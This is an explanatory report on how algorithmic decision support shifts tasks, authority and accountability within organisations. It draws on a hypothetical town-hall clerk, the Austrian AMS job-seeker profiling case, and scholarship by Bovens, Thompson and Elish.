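# Responsibility gaps when algorithmic decision support changes who does what in an organisation

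## What do task, responsibility, accountability and authority mean in an organisation?

Decision support software produces a score, ranking or recommendation that a person, who remains the formal decision-maker, should take into account when deciding a case. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, describe its spread through personnel management, welfare, credit, policing and criminal sentencing. They observe that in many of these workplaces, the people who decide keep the final responsibility for the decision, but most of them have no say in whether or how to use the software. Their work changes, although the organisation chart stays much the same. Whether anyone can still properly answer for a decision then depends on who has the task, who is responsible for it, who is accountable for it and who has authority over it. People tend to confuse these four things in everyday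 speech.

### Decision support and full automation

Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, a review of the literature on accountability for algorithms, sorts systems by how much a human takes part, using a scheme from the debate about AI in warfare. With a human in the loop, the system suggests an action and nothing happens until a person consents. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a person halts it. With the human out of the loop, the decision is fully automated and nobody oversees the individual case. Decision support is the human-in-the-loop arrangement, and it differs from the other two in that no decision takes effect by default. If the official who handles a case is off sick, the case waits under decision support, whereas a system with a human on the loop would decide it anyway.

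The line is less clear in practice than on paper. A public algorithm register lists Avola, a tool for caseworkers who decide on benefits, as decision support, with the final say left to the caseworker. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this assurance comforting but shaky, because caseworkers or their managers may come to treat the tool's logic as objective. Wieringa cites a similar point by the public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis, that the more decisive a system's output is, the less discretion its user has. They contrast the street-level official, who has wide discretion, with the screen-level official, whose discretion is narrowed by software, and with system-level bureaucracy, where software has replaced the official. A tool therefore counts as decision support if a person has the formal right to decide, but we can infer little from that right about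 how much the person really decides.

### One clerk and her team leader

In a hypothetical town hall, a clerk decides applications for a heating allowance. She works under a team leader, and for now her only software is a database.

A *task* is a piece of work that the organisation assigns to someone. The clerk's task is to decide the applications in her queue. The team leader's tasks include sharing out the files and checking a sample of the decisions.

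*Responsibility* is the obligation to carry out a task satisfactorily and to deal with problems in it. The clerk has to do more than close every file. She has to ask for a missing payslip, and if she discovers that she refused someone on the wrong income figure, she has to correct the mistake or take it to somebody who can.

*Accountability* is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. If the team leader asks why she turned down a pensioner, she must justify her decision, and she may get a warning if her answer is poor.

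*Authority* is the permission and practical access needed to decide, change, correct or stop something. The rules may allow the clerk to correct an applicant's income, but if her login only lets her read the record, she lacks the authority to correct it. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided. If the team leader has to sign every refusal, and signs forty a day without opening a file, he has the formal authority over refusals but the clerk has most of the real authority.

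Now the town buys a system that scores each application and recommends approval or refusal. The town is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the provider is the organisation that develops or sells it. The clerk may override the system, which means deciding differently from its recommendation, and her job description need not change. But there are now more things someone could have authority over. Adensamer and colleagues ask separately who may halt the system altogether, who may change how staff use it, who may correct entries in its database and who may introduce security measures. A clerk with an unlimited right to override may have none of these powers.

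### What a manager can hand over

People most often confuse responsibility with accountability. To avoid overlap between the two, *Accountability and responsibility defined* (McGrath and Whitty, 2018) defines responsibility as the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily and accountability as the liability to ensure that it is done satisfactorily. The clerk is responsible for deciding applications well, and the team leader is accountable for ensuring that she does.

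The difference between responsibility and accountability matters most when a manager delegates work. As Adensamer and colleagues summarise the argument, a manager can delegate responsibility, but usually cannot delegate accountability that comes from legislation or from the organisation. A team leader who gives a clerk a batch of files also gives her the obligation to decide them properly. If something goes wrong with that batch, the team leader still has to answer for it to the head of department.

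Who is accountable also depends on the task and the level in the organisation. The team leader holds the clerk to account for her decisions and has to account to the head of department for the running of the team. McGrath and Whitty also distinguish between accountabilities that come from legislation and those that come from the organisation. A statute might oblige the town itself to award the allowance lawfully, and reorganising the town hall would not change that obligation. The team leader's duty to report on his team comes from the town's own rules, which the town can rewrite.

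Some management texts define accountability more strictly. Under a definition from the UK's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, reproduced on the construction wiki Designing Buildings, several people can share responsibility but only one can be accountable, and that person has yes-or-no authority and a veto. This definition leaves no way to describe a manager who must answer for a system's results but has no power to stop it, though it may be sound advice for running a building project. If accountability is defined without reference to authority, we can ask whether the same person has both.

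McGrath and Whitty (2019), in *Governance terminology confusion in management and project management reference documents*, repeat their earlier argument that accountability "is meaningless for a machine or a despot" and becomes necessary once people share power. A despot has no superior or peer who is entitled to ask him to account for his actions.

### Accountability to whom?

The most widely used account of accountability comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but research on algorithms has adopted his definition.

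Bovens breaks accountability down into seven elements, which he uses to distinguish it from related ideas. A town that publishes its refusal rates is being transparent, but publication alone brings no scrutiny by a specific forum. Consulting residents before launching the scheme is participation, because accountability in his sense concerns what someone has already done. An order from the team leader to the clerks is control, a much broader category than accountability. The disputed element is consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since otherwise being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. He nevertheless prefers the softer word "consequences", which leaves room for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can be very effective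 in getting people redress.

Wieringa condenses the framework into five parts: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. These are easy to identify for a single refusal in the town hall. The clerk is the actor, the team leader is the forum, and their relationship is one of command. The content of her account is her reasons for the refusal, and the criteria he applies are the rules of the scheme. The consequence may be a reversed decision or a remark in her appraisal.

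A scoring system makes the first constituent harder to fill. Wieringa distinguishes three roles an actor may have, which are the decision makers who decide what the system should do, the developers who build it and the users who work with it. Each can account for only part of the result. The clerk can explain why she followed a recommendation, but not why somebody else, perhaps two years earlier, accepted the system's error rate. Inspecting the software would not tell her either because, as Wieringa points out, seeing how a system works does not explain why anyone judged it good enough.

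An organisation can give software part of the clerk's work, but accountability for that work stays with people and organisations, or else nobody has it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that being accountable is a status, much like being a company director, which institutions confer on those they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, or make it feel remorse. This is a good reason not to treat the software itself as the actor, although Wieringa remarks that Bovens's logic, on which those who receive delegated work must account for it, would seem to point that way.

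One refusal can also come before several forums at once. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. They ask for different information and apply different standards, so they may well reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Four forums matter most for the heating allowance.

| Forum | What it might ask about a refusal | What might follow |
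|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Did the clerk apply the rules and keep up with her queue? | Correction, a poor appraisal, discipline |
| Auditor | Do the files show how staff reached their decisions? | A critical report, which others must enforce |
| Court | Was the refusal lawful? | An order to the town to decide again |
| Applicant | Why did I not get the allowance? | A complaint or an appeal |

A clerk who accepts every recommendation within a minute may satisfy a team leader who mainly watches the queue, but may not satisfy a court that wants to see reasons. In their hospital study *Multiple Accountability Relationships Matrix*, Bergsteiner and Avery (2006) complain that analysts often overlook such multiple pressures.

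The applicant's place in the table is the least secure. For Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, a decision-maker who uses algorithms must give reasons to the people it decides about, and may face some form of sanction if they find the reasons inadequate. Bovens is more doubtful that clients and citizens can serve as forums, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction. An applicant who can appeal is in a much stronger position than one who can only write a letter.

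The clerk does not appear in person before all four forums, either. Bovens describes several ways in which a forum can pick out someone to answer for an organisation. It can address the organisation as a legal body, as courts often do. It can start with the head, who takes the blame outside and then questions subordinates inside. A middle manager like the team leader is then a forum to those below him and an actor to those above. It can also hold any member to account for the whole organisation, though Bovens thinks this is seldom fair outside small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each individual by his or her own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. Bovens considers this individual approach morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to find out who did what, which is often very difficult for an outsider and is known as the problem of many hands.

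### The usage adopted here

Writers use these words inconsistently. McGrath (2021) writes in *Accountability and Responsibility* that many dictionaries define the two terms by reference to each other. Nordberg, in *Filling empty vessels* (2024), calls them fuzzy terms that are widely used in muddled ways. In *Responsibility, accountability, authority*, the Project Management Institute, a professional body, appears to treat the difference as one of degree, with accountability the stronger word. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell makes responsibility one of five dimensions of accountability. Language also plays a part, since French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability", as Bovens notes.

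Research on AI repeats this confusion of terms and adds to it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models and found that researchers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, uses "accountability vacuum" and "responsibility gap" for the same thing.

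The rest of this report uses responsibility in McGrath and Whitty's sense, widened to include dealing with problems in the task, and accountability in Bovens's sense. These definitions do not fit together perfectly, because McGrath and Whitty include in the team leader's accountability making sure that the clerk decides well, which he has to do before anyone asks him about it. Here, that duty is a responsibility attached to his task of supervising, and his accountability is his obligation to answer to the head of department when she asks how he carried it out. The rule about delegation still applies, so he can pass on the files but still has to answer for them.

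Adensamer and colleagues add that an employee can be responsible only if she has the skills and knowledge to question a system's output, and only for what she has scope to decide. A responsibility gap exists when responsibility for a decision or its consequences is unassigned, is unclear, or rests on someone who lacks the knowledge or authority to bear it. The town hall has such a gap if nobody there has the job of noticing that the scores have gone wrong, or if the job belongs to a clerk who cannot find out how the scores are produced.

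## What changes in people's work when decision support is introduced?

When a town hall introduces a scoring system, the clerk keeps the same cases and the right to decide them, but checking the system's output replaces much of her old work. Some tasks are new to the organisation. Some of the information behind a decision is now in a model she may not be able to inspect. The people who chose the model and the score below which it recommends refusal have gained influence over decisions that are still formally hers.

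### Tasks: from judging cases to checking outputs

Before the system was introduced, the clerk read each application, worked out the household's income, considered anything unusual and made a decision. Now she sees a score and a recommendation when she opens the file, and has to judge whether they are sound. Adensamer and colleagues warn that this can drastically change a caseworker's job, from evaluating individual files to controlling and questioning how a computer system works. Besides knowing the rules of the scheme and how to read a payslip, she must now know which facts the model uses, which applicants it tends to get wrong, and how small the difference can be between a score just above the threshold and one just below it. Employers often expect her to work faster as well, and her training won't cover the new tasks unless someone updates it.

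How well someone can check a system's output depends a good deal on experience. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used at work. One radiologist, whose software flags possible abnormalities on scans, wanted it to warn him when the thickness or angle of the image slices limited its performance. Experienced clinicians preferred brief signals to compare with their own judgement. Less experienced ones needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but the systems gave everybody the same display. One physician found the tools too opaque to learn from during her training and began using them only after developing her judgement in other ways.

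The town hall could have the same problem after a few years. A clerk who decided applications by hand for a decade can compare a recommendation with what she would have done, but a colleague who joined after the system was introduced may never have decided a case without a recommendation.

Some of the new work is not part of handling any single application. Someone has to maintain the data, because a wrong income figure now affects the applicant's score as well as the clerk's decision, and may slightly change other people's scores if the provider later refits the model on the town's records. Someone also has to monitor the results, for instance by checking whether the households the town refused were ineligible and whether the scores still make sense after a rise in fuel prices. The town hall had no such task before it used scores, so no existing job description covers it.

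Staff already had to explain results to clients, but decision support makes this harder. A clerk who refused an application herself could explain her reasoning to the applicant, but now she may have to account for a result she did not work out. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank employees who had to tell customers whether an automated underwriting system had approved or refused their loans. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," said one banker. A loan officer saw educating clients as part of his job, but found it hard when the system might return only "no" or "refer with caution". When two friends in very similar situations applied and only one got a loan, he could do little more than apologise.

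These employees wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different result. An employee facing a customer needs reasons she can pass on, preferably with some advice about what to do next, whereas a doctor checking a diagnosis needs reasons she can test against her own knowledge.

### Information: what the model uses and what the employee knows

An employee may never see some of the data a model uses, and may learn facts that are never entered into it. The heating allowance score might depend on payment records from the energy company and patterns in ten thousand past applications, but the clerk sees only the score. She may also have heard from the applicant that the son who pays half the rent is moving out next week, which the score doesn't take into account.

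Staff who know something relevant about a case may have little opportunity to act on it. Two bank branch managers told Lee and colleagues about customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. In their professional experience, the system's decision did not fully reflect these customers' circumstances, but the software gave them few ways to register an exception, attach the context or change the result. One manager acknowledged that the system handled far more applications than staff used to, and faster, but complained that it left them without information they needed to help customers.

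Patterns across many cases are harder still for an individual employee to see. At a multinational chain where software assigned staff to work stations, a crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. He guessed that speed was a factor but could not find out. Explaining one day's assignment would not have helped him much, because he was asking about the criteria and about assignments over a longer period. The clerk has the same difficulty. If the model recommends refusal too often for one district, she will notice at most a few odd cases in her own queue, while someone with access to all the files could find the pattern in an afternoon.

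The crew member also missed the contact he used to have with managers and other workers. People had used these conversations to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn the job. Without them, an organisation loses an informal way of hearing that something has gone wrong.

How much an employee can find out about a system's results depends partly on a purchase she had no say in. *The Lifecycle of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) treats the choice between a transparent and an opaque model as a strategic decision for managers, with ethical consequences. Machine-learning systems can process more variables and adapt to new data, but even their creators may struggle to explain the results. In hiring, this makes it harder to spot bias the model has learned from past recruitment. Marabelli and colleagues therefore advise organisations to use opaque models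 only where they need them. They also treat the speed of development as a strategic choice with ethical consequences. A town that rushes its system into use with little testing leaves its clerks to discover the errors, and an opaque model makes those errors harder to recognise.

### Authority: who settles the outcome

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the right to choose between projects but must work to find out what each is worth. With probability E she succeeds and picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are close enough for his proposal to be better than doing nothing. If he is informed with probability e, he effectively makes the choice in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, without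 the right to decide. Software that produces a recommendation for every file corresponds to e = 1, so its share is 1 − E.

Suppose the clerk has seven hours, or 420 minutes, to sign 40 files. Examining a file independently takes her 30 minutes, while reading the recommendation and signing takes two. She can then examine 12 files and sign the other 28 on the strength of the recommendation:

12 × 30 + 28 × 2 = 416 minutes

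She has formal authority over all 40 files but real authority over about 12, so E is 12/40, or 0.3. The recommendation determines the outcome for the remaining 0.7.

This also makes her override rate hard to interpret. Suppose she would disagree with the recommendation in four of her 40 daily files if she examined them all. If she picks the 12 files she examines at random, she finds on average 1.2 of those four (0.3 × 4) and signs the other 2.8. She overrides 3 percent of the files, so her team leader might conclude that she agrees with the system 97 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent.

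The share 1 − E is only a rough estimate. A clerk who picks out the doubtful files will catch more errors than one who picks at random, though seeing the score first may also influence how she judges the files she examines. The estimate also assumes that she follows the recommendation whenever she has no time to check it, which employees do not always do. Adensamer and colleagues cite Christin's study of criminal justice and web journalism, in which managers praised their new systems while employees avoided using them as much as possible. The crew member at the chain similarly said that after an inspector complained, staff followed the scheduling system for a while and then went back to doing what they wanted. Workers in such places keep much of the real authority, even if the rules give them little.

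Workload has a large effect on E. With 20 files instead of 40, the clerk could examine 13 of them (13 × 30 + 7 × 2 = 404 minutes), and E would rise to 0.65. The manager who sets the length of the queue therefore also determines how much the clerk really decides, perhaps without realising it.

The comparison with Aghion and Tirole is imperfect because their subordinate has interests of his own, whereas the software's recommendations depend on the people who built and configured it. If the town's software recommends refusal below a score of 50 and a manager raises the threshold to 55, the recommendation for some of the 28 unexamined files will change from approval to refusal, and the clerk will still sign them.

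*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) draws on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines to describe how discretion moved from caseworkers to system designers, and to the legal and policy staff who helped them translate statutes into decision rules. A statute might, for example, grant a heating allowance to households in "serious need". A clerk can interpret those words for each household, but a designer has to turn them into something a computer can calculate, such as heating costs above a tenth of income, and that interpretation then applies to every household.

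Bovens and Zouridis worried about what this meant for the constitutional state, whose safeguards mostly concern officials who decide cases. Their clearest examples were fully automated systems. With decision support, the clerk can still depart from the designer's interpretation in the files she has time to examine. Adensamer and colleagues add that the power often passes to outside developers, who know less than the employees about how the system is used each day and what effects it has. But a manager inside the organisation can just as well set a threshold.

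Making a system's recommendations the default can shift authority even if the software doesn't change. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments and employees must justify overriding them, which gives the system more influence over what people do.

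There can be good reasons for a default. A supply chain analyst whom Lee and colleagues interviewed complained about workers who ignored the system's output, because doing so "breaks everything for everyone else". His argument is strongest where one person's work depends on another's. It applies less well to the heating allowance, where approving one household's application does not disrupt the next.

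### Who decides and who has to explain

Lee and colleagues compared their interviews by asking who made the consequential decision, who could contest it and who had to explain it to others. They found that the AI systems had three roles, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

| Role of the system | Workers interviewed | Who decided | Who had to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors using diagnostic support or image detection | The doctor | The doctor, for her or his own decision |
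| Arbiter | Five bank employees using automated loan underwriting | The system | The employee, to the customer |
| Manager | Five workers in scheduling, recruitment, marketing and supply chains | The system's output was the expected course of action | Anyone who departed from it |

The bank employees were hardly using decision support in the strict sense, since they had little left to decide. They resembled staff who deliver the results of an automated process. Lee and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between accountability and authority, in which the employee answers to the customer for an outcome that somebody or something else determined.

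The distinction between assistant and manager is more useful for the town hall, because both kinds of system can be limited to making recommendations. Lee and colleagues based it on what the workplace expected. They classed the medical systems as assistants because doctors evaluated and overrode outputs as a normal part of their professional practice. They classed a system as a manager if staff were expected to follow it and had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director, who on paper could choose any candidate, said that after the AI recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". In a town hall, the same scoring system could become an assistant or a manager, depending on how team leaders react to the first few overrides.

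Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that each role coincided almost entirely with one field of work. Doctors' freedom to override the software may therefore come more from their long training and strong professional tradition of deciding for themselves than from the software's place in their work. Lee and colleagues interviewed only workers, not the executives who introduced the systems, the designers who built them or the customers who received the explanations. A bank's managers might have described more room for exceptions than its branch staff knew about.

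### Profiling job seekers in Austria

Tasks, information and authority can move together, as in the plans for a system at Austria's public employment service, the AMS. The AMS began developing the system in 2016, tested it from late 2018 and intended to make it compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. A statistical model sorted job seekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. Group A had at least a 66 percent chance of working for 90 days within seven months. Group C had a 25 percent chance or less of working for 180 days within two years, and group B was everyone else. The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in group C could still use 90 to 95 percent of the support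 measures, but not expensive specialist training.

Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, studied documents from December 2017 to August 2019, including concept papers by the developer, Synthesis, and the AMS's answers to official inquiries. They could not observe advisers using the finished system because the AMS was still working out how it would fit into consultations, so their evidence is about what the AMS and its developer intended.

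Some of the most consequential decisions were about numbers. The AMS chose the periods of seven months and two years, and Austria's ombudsman board criticised it for not making clear how and why. Synthesis first reported that it had set the thresholds by a statistical criterion, maximising the combined rate of correct predictions for people who found work and people who did not. The AMS later explained that it had placed them so that errors would tend to fall in group B and fewer people would lose support through a wrong classification. This is a reasonable value judgement, but the advisers did not make it. One percentage point could still decide whether somebody received full support, and the developer's first paper gave no guidance on such borderline cases.

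The model and the adviser also used different information. According to a judgment on the case by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the model's inputs included age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties, previous career and the regional labour market. They did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing, which an adviser might well learn about in an interview. The model used only three levels for education.

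Advisers could not see which predictions were wrong. The weights came from the records of hundreds of thousands of people, and Allhutter and colleagues doubted that advisers could relate them to one person's situation. But according to PPC Land, the AMS gave advisers a detailed explanation of each classification, and every regional office had a representative who could check whether a doubtful one was plausible.

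The developer's first concept paper did not cover how advisers would use the system day to day. The AMS and Synthesis described the advisers' new duties only after outside inquiries. Advisers were to discuss the classification with the job seeker, name the factors that had influenced it most and take account of qualities the model left out, such as social skills. If they overruled the classification, they were to give their reasons. The AMS had presented the system as a way to make counselling more efficient, but advisers who took these duties seriously would have needed longer consultations.

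Allhutter and colleagues conclude that advisers had to justify any change to the classification, but they describe no duty to justify accepting it. An adviser who agreed with the system would still have had to tell the job seeker about the main factors, but apparently not why she found the result convincing. Agreeing was therefore easier, especially when many people were waiting.

Other rules might have reduced this imbalance. If a job seeker explicitly disagreed with the adviser about his prospects, the adviser had to record this in the agreement on his support, as the Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted. According to PPC Land, the AMS also tracked advisers' corrections so that it could intervene if someone routinely accepted the calculated result. This might have made uncritical agreement riskier for advisers, although an adviser who rarely makes corrections may have clients whom the model classifies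 well.

The legal dispute was about whether the advisers really made the decisions. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that no sufficiently precise law permitted this use of personal data, and that the system involved automated individual decisions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but objected that they did not bind the AMS and that some decisions might in practice be based on the profile alone.

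The Federal Administrative Court cancelled the ban in December 2020. It held that the advisers made the final decision, and that the case did not cover whether they might routinely adopt the calculated result in their short consultations. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled this ruling, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the system. It pointed to their training, their interviews with job seekers and the controls on how they used the system, and saw no sign that they would treat the score as decisive. It allowed no further ordinary appeal, but the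 data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The AMS never made the system compulsory, so nobody could observe how advisers would have used their authority if the system had operated nationwide.

By the time the court ruled in its favour, the AMS no longer had the system. It had deleted all the data and development work in autumn 2020, at a loss of around 2.5 million euros, and its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound nevertheless reads the ruling as support for the system's continued use.

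A later evaluation, *Algorithmic Profiling*, found no systematic evidence that support programmes were less effective for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium prospects. It concluded that moving resources between these groups, as the AMS proposed, would not bring the expected efficiency gains. An adviser could have moved a client from group C to group B if she thought the model had underestimated his prospects, but she could not have overridden the policy's assumption that everyone left in group C had less to gain from support.

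## How do these changes leave responsibility unclear or unassigned?

If the AMS's assumption about group C had harmed people, an inquiry would have had trouble establishing whose job it was to notice. Adensamer and colleagues trace such gaps to three problems: employees may lack the knowledge or training for their new tasks, they may lack the authority to correct the system, or the responsibility may not belong to anyone.

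### Employees who lack the knowledge

Adensamer and colleagues warn that a clerk without adequate support for her new tasks may lose practical influence over decisions while remaining just as responsible for them.

Suppose the heating allowance model treats a low energy bill as a sign that a household needs little help. An elderly man scores 44, below the threshold of 50, because he heats only one room and wears his coat in the others. A clerk who knows that the model uses payment records might guess why his bill is low and phone him, but one who sees only the score has little reason to doubt it. Catching such errors is now part of the clerk's job, and a course on the scheme's rules would not teach her how.

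Better training can solve only part of the problem. Adensamer and colleagues cite ethnographic work by Kolkman, who found the transparency of algorithmic models "at best problematic and at worst unattainable" even for people who work with them professionally. But the clerk only needs to recognise a doubtful case, and colleagues can help her with that. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a case in which data analysts help service technicians understand why software flagged an outlier and which data were decisive. It stresses that employers have to make time for this during normal work. A clerk who needs 416 of her 420 minutes to get through the queue has only four minutes left for it.

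Explanations can also make people look more in control than they are. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations produced after the fact may obscure the developers' responsibility and shift it to vulnerable people, such as patients, who wrongly appear to have had control. Similarly, if the clerk's screen lists the main factors behind each score, an appeal board may assume that she understood and endorsed them.

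### Employees who lack the authority

A clerk may recognise an error and still be unable to correct its cause. Suppose she works out that the model misjudges households that have no ordinary bills because they use prepayment meters. She can override the recommendation when she handles one of their applications, but she can't change the model. If ten clerks share the work equally and eight such applications arrive each day, she will see fewer than one a day on average. The others will go to colleagues who may not know about the fault.

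Adensamer and colleagues call the bias of individual decision-makers "retail bias" and the bias of a system applied to everyone "wholesale bias". When a clerk overrides the system, it helps that applicant but doesn't correct the wholesale bias.

They give discrimination as an example. An employer can hold an employee to account if she unlawfully discriminates in her decisions. They argue that the employer cannot hold her to account if the discrimination comes from a system it told her to use without enabling her to scrutinise the model and its data.

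The clerk would not need to be allowed to rewrite the software herself. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022), a shorter German version of the article, includes in this authority the power to have someone else make the necessary changes. The clerk might therefore have enough authority if a named colleague had to investigate her report and could suspend the recommendations for prepayment households, but not if she could only write to an email address that nobody had to read.

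### Responsibilities that nobody has

When an organisation introduces decision support, it divides the work among the managers who choose the system, the staff who fit it into existing procedures, developers, testers, auditors, security specialists and the employees who decide cases. Adensamer and colleagues observe that it is often unclear which of them is responsible in practice for a decision made partly by an algorithm and partly by a person. They call this unassigned responsibility a "responsibility vacuum".

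Responsibility can go unassigned even when everyone does their job. Suppose fuel prices rise by a third, and the model, built on older data, begins to underestimate how much help people need. The provider fixes faults customers report, the IT department keeps the system running, the clerks check individual files, and the team leader samples their decisions for compliance with the rules. Refusals rise for months because nobody is responsible for comparing the scores with households' actual circumstances.

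Monitoring seems to be a common omission. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) reports that 75 percent of organisations have adopted policies on using AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. Responsibility is unassigned only where nobody was given the task of monitoring, and these figures don't separate those organisations from ones where somebody had the task and neglected it.

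If the town added monitoring to the clerk's job description, she would be responsible for something she lacks the knowledge and authority to do, because she sees only her own queue and cannot alter the model. The gap would remain, and it would be harder to spot because every box on the chart would have a name in it.

### Overlapping roles and outside vendors

A problem can go unattended when two people are responsible for it, just as it can when nobody is. Adensamer and colleagues give an example in which two people must both ensure that a system meets its targets, and their tool for mapping responsibilities flags this as a possible overlap. In the town hall, the head of department and the head of IT might both be responsible for the accuracy of the scores. When refusals rise, the head of department assumes the cause is a data problem and the head of IT assumes it is benefits policy, so each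 leaves it to the other. This is the practical reason for the rule that only one person can be accountable. Overlap can still be useful, since two people who check independently may catch more errors than one, provided they have agreed who acts on what they find.

In the same illustration, an outside company develops the software, so part of the responsibility may lie outside the employer's chain of command. The team leader can tell a clerk to recheck a file, but can have the vendor's engineer recheck the model only if the contract gives the town that right.

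The vendor may also have deliberately limited its liability. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "ownership without liability", where software companies keep the rights to their products but deny responsibility for them, often through their terms of service. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her work in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and conclude that the effort to restore accountability is still incomplete.

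Deployers cannot always pass responsibility on, either. Under *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), an organisation that outsources development of its system keeps primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce explanations. Whether the town can meet this obligation depends largely on what its purchasing officer asked for before signing the contract.

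### Many hands

Thompson (1980) observed that so many public officials contribute to a decision, and in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Bovens raised this "problem of many hands" as an obstacle for outsiders who want to find out who did what. Nissenbaum applied it to computing and listed it as a barrier to accountability, along with ownership without liability, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable and the temptation to blame the computer.

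Adensamer and colleagues regard unassigned responsibility as related to the problem of many hands but distinct from it. In a problem of many hands, several people contributed to the harm, and it is difficult to divide the blame among them. When responsibility is unassigned, there may be no blame to divide, because the harm resulted from the lack of a check that nobody was required to make. A town could assign every task and still have a problem of many hands, for instance if a wrongful refusal resulted from a small mistake by the vendor, a rushed test by the IT department and a hasty signature by the clerk. Unassigned responsibility does not require many contributors and could occur in an office of two people.

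Thompson is more optimistic than most about finding responsible individuals. In his later *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds a person responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it cleared one official it would clear them all, and nobody would be responsible.

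He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. If investigators ask who caused the harm from wrongful refusals, they may end up with a dozen names, but if they ask who failed to recheck the scores after fuel prices rose, they may find one person or discover that nobody had the job. A precise question can therefore show whether many people shared responsibility or the task was never assigned.

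Even so, Thompson accepts that a large organisation can do more damage than its members are individually to blame for. He proposes appointing people to look for faults in how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes, so that others know whom to blame if the faults persist. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know most about an office tend to have friends in it. Thompson concedes that, ironically, his solution creates more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

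### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes an inquiry holds someone responsible who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Their managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but kept the reactor running. Within a fortnight, the *Los Angeles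 Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish objects that the attention given to the operators left out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it, though she does not deny that the operators made things worse.

Her analysis of aviation shows how formal rules can produce this outcome. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, although software does most of the flying. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed. A town hall would have a similar rule if its contract treated the scoring system as sound whenever a clerk had the chance to override it.

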